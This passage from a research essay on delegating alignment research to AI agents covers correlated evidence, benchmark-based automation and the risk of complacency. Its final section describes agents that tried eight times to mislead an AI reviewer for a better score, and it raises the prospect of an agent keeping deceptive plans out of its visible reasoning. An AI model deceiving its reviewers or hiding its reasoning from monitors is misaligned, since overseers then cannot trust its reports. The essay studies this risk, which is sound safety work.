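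Combining good studies can also produce a bad conclusion. Suppose a laboratory starts with even odds that a model is safe and runs ten experiments, each giving a result that is twice as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If the experiments are independent, the odds of safety become 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. But if all ten depend on the same doubtful method, they may provide little more evidence than one experiment, which would give odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. A report that treated them as independent would then be badly overconfident, even if every experiment was done honestly and correctly.

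Carlsmith's plan to begin with experimental work reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even a task that looks clear requires many judgements. An AI that searches another model for bad behaviour has to decide what behaviour to look for, how to set up the situation and how to present what it finds. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a wrong judgement, but a laboratory that wrongly concludes that a powerful AI is safe may deploy it before anyone discovers the mistake.

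Chen and colleagues replied to this argument in August 2026. They consider their task comparatively safe to automate because they use benchmarks to determine whether a method works. The first version of their paper contrasted "an objective benchmark" with "a fallible human". The revised version draws a more modest contrast between evaluations fixed in advance and open-ended human judgement. The change seems right, because people chose the benchmarks and AI models grade the answers on some of them. Chen and colleagues also accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

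Other work from 2026 supports delegation in the same limited area. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. In both cases, the agents worked towards goals that researchers could measure.

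The two sides therefore disagree less about the present results than about what laboratories should infer from them. Carlsmith's approach gives laboratories a good reason to use agents now for measurable problems, including catching errors in AI research. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes could make people complacent about handing over the rest of the work. The rejected papers are a reason to take that warning seriously, because the model that wrote them had done so well when it had a score to improve. A laboratory that saw only the scores would probably have expected much better papers.

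### Whether anyone has documented deliberate manipulation

None of these works reports an AI deliberately manipulating people through safety advice. The eight attempts to mislead the reviewer come closest. The agents were proposing safety methods, their reasoning showed a plan to disguise something, and the disguise would have failed if the reviewer had understood it. But the reviewer was another AI, the agents seem to have wanted a better score rather than a harmful model, and none of the eight methods ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted.

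The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more careful agent might keep its plan out of its written reasoning. Kirgis and colleagues had only five runs. Even if one run in ten involved manipulation, there would be a 59% chance of seeing none in five runs. Neither team asked an AI for a broad theory of safety, which would give it the most opportunity to mislead.

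Successful manipulation would also be hard to recognise, because any flaw the operators later found in the oracle's advice could look like an honest mistake. An experiment might give stronger evidence of intent if the oracle explained the same design to several kinds of reviewer and disclosed the flaw only to those likely to find it anyway.
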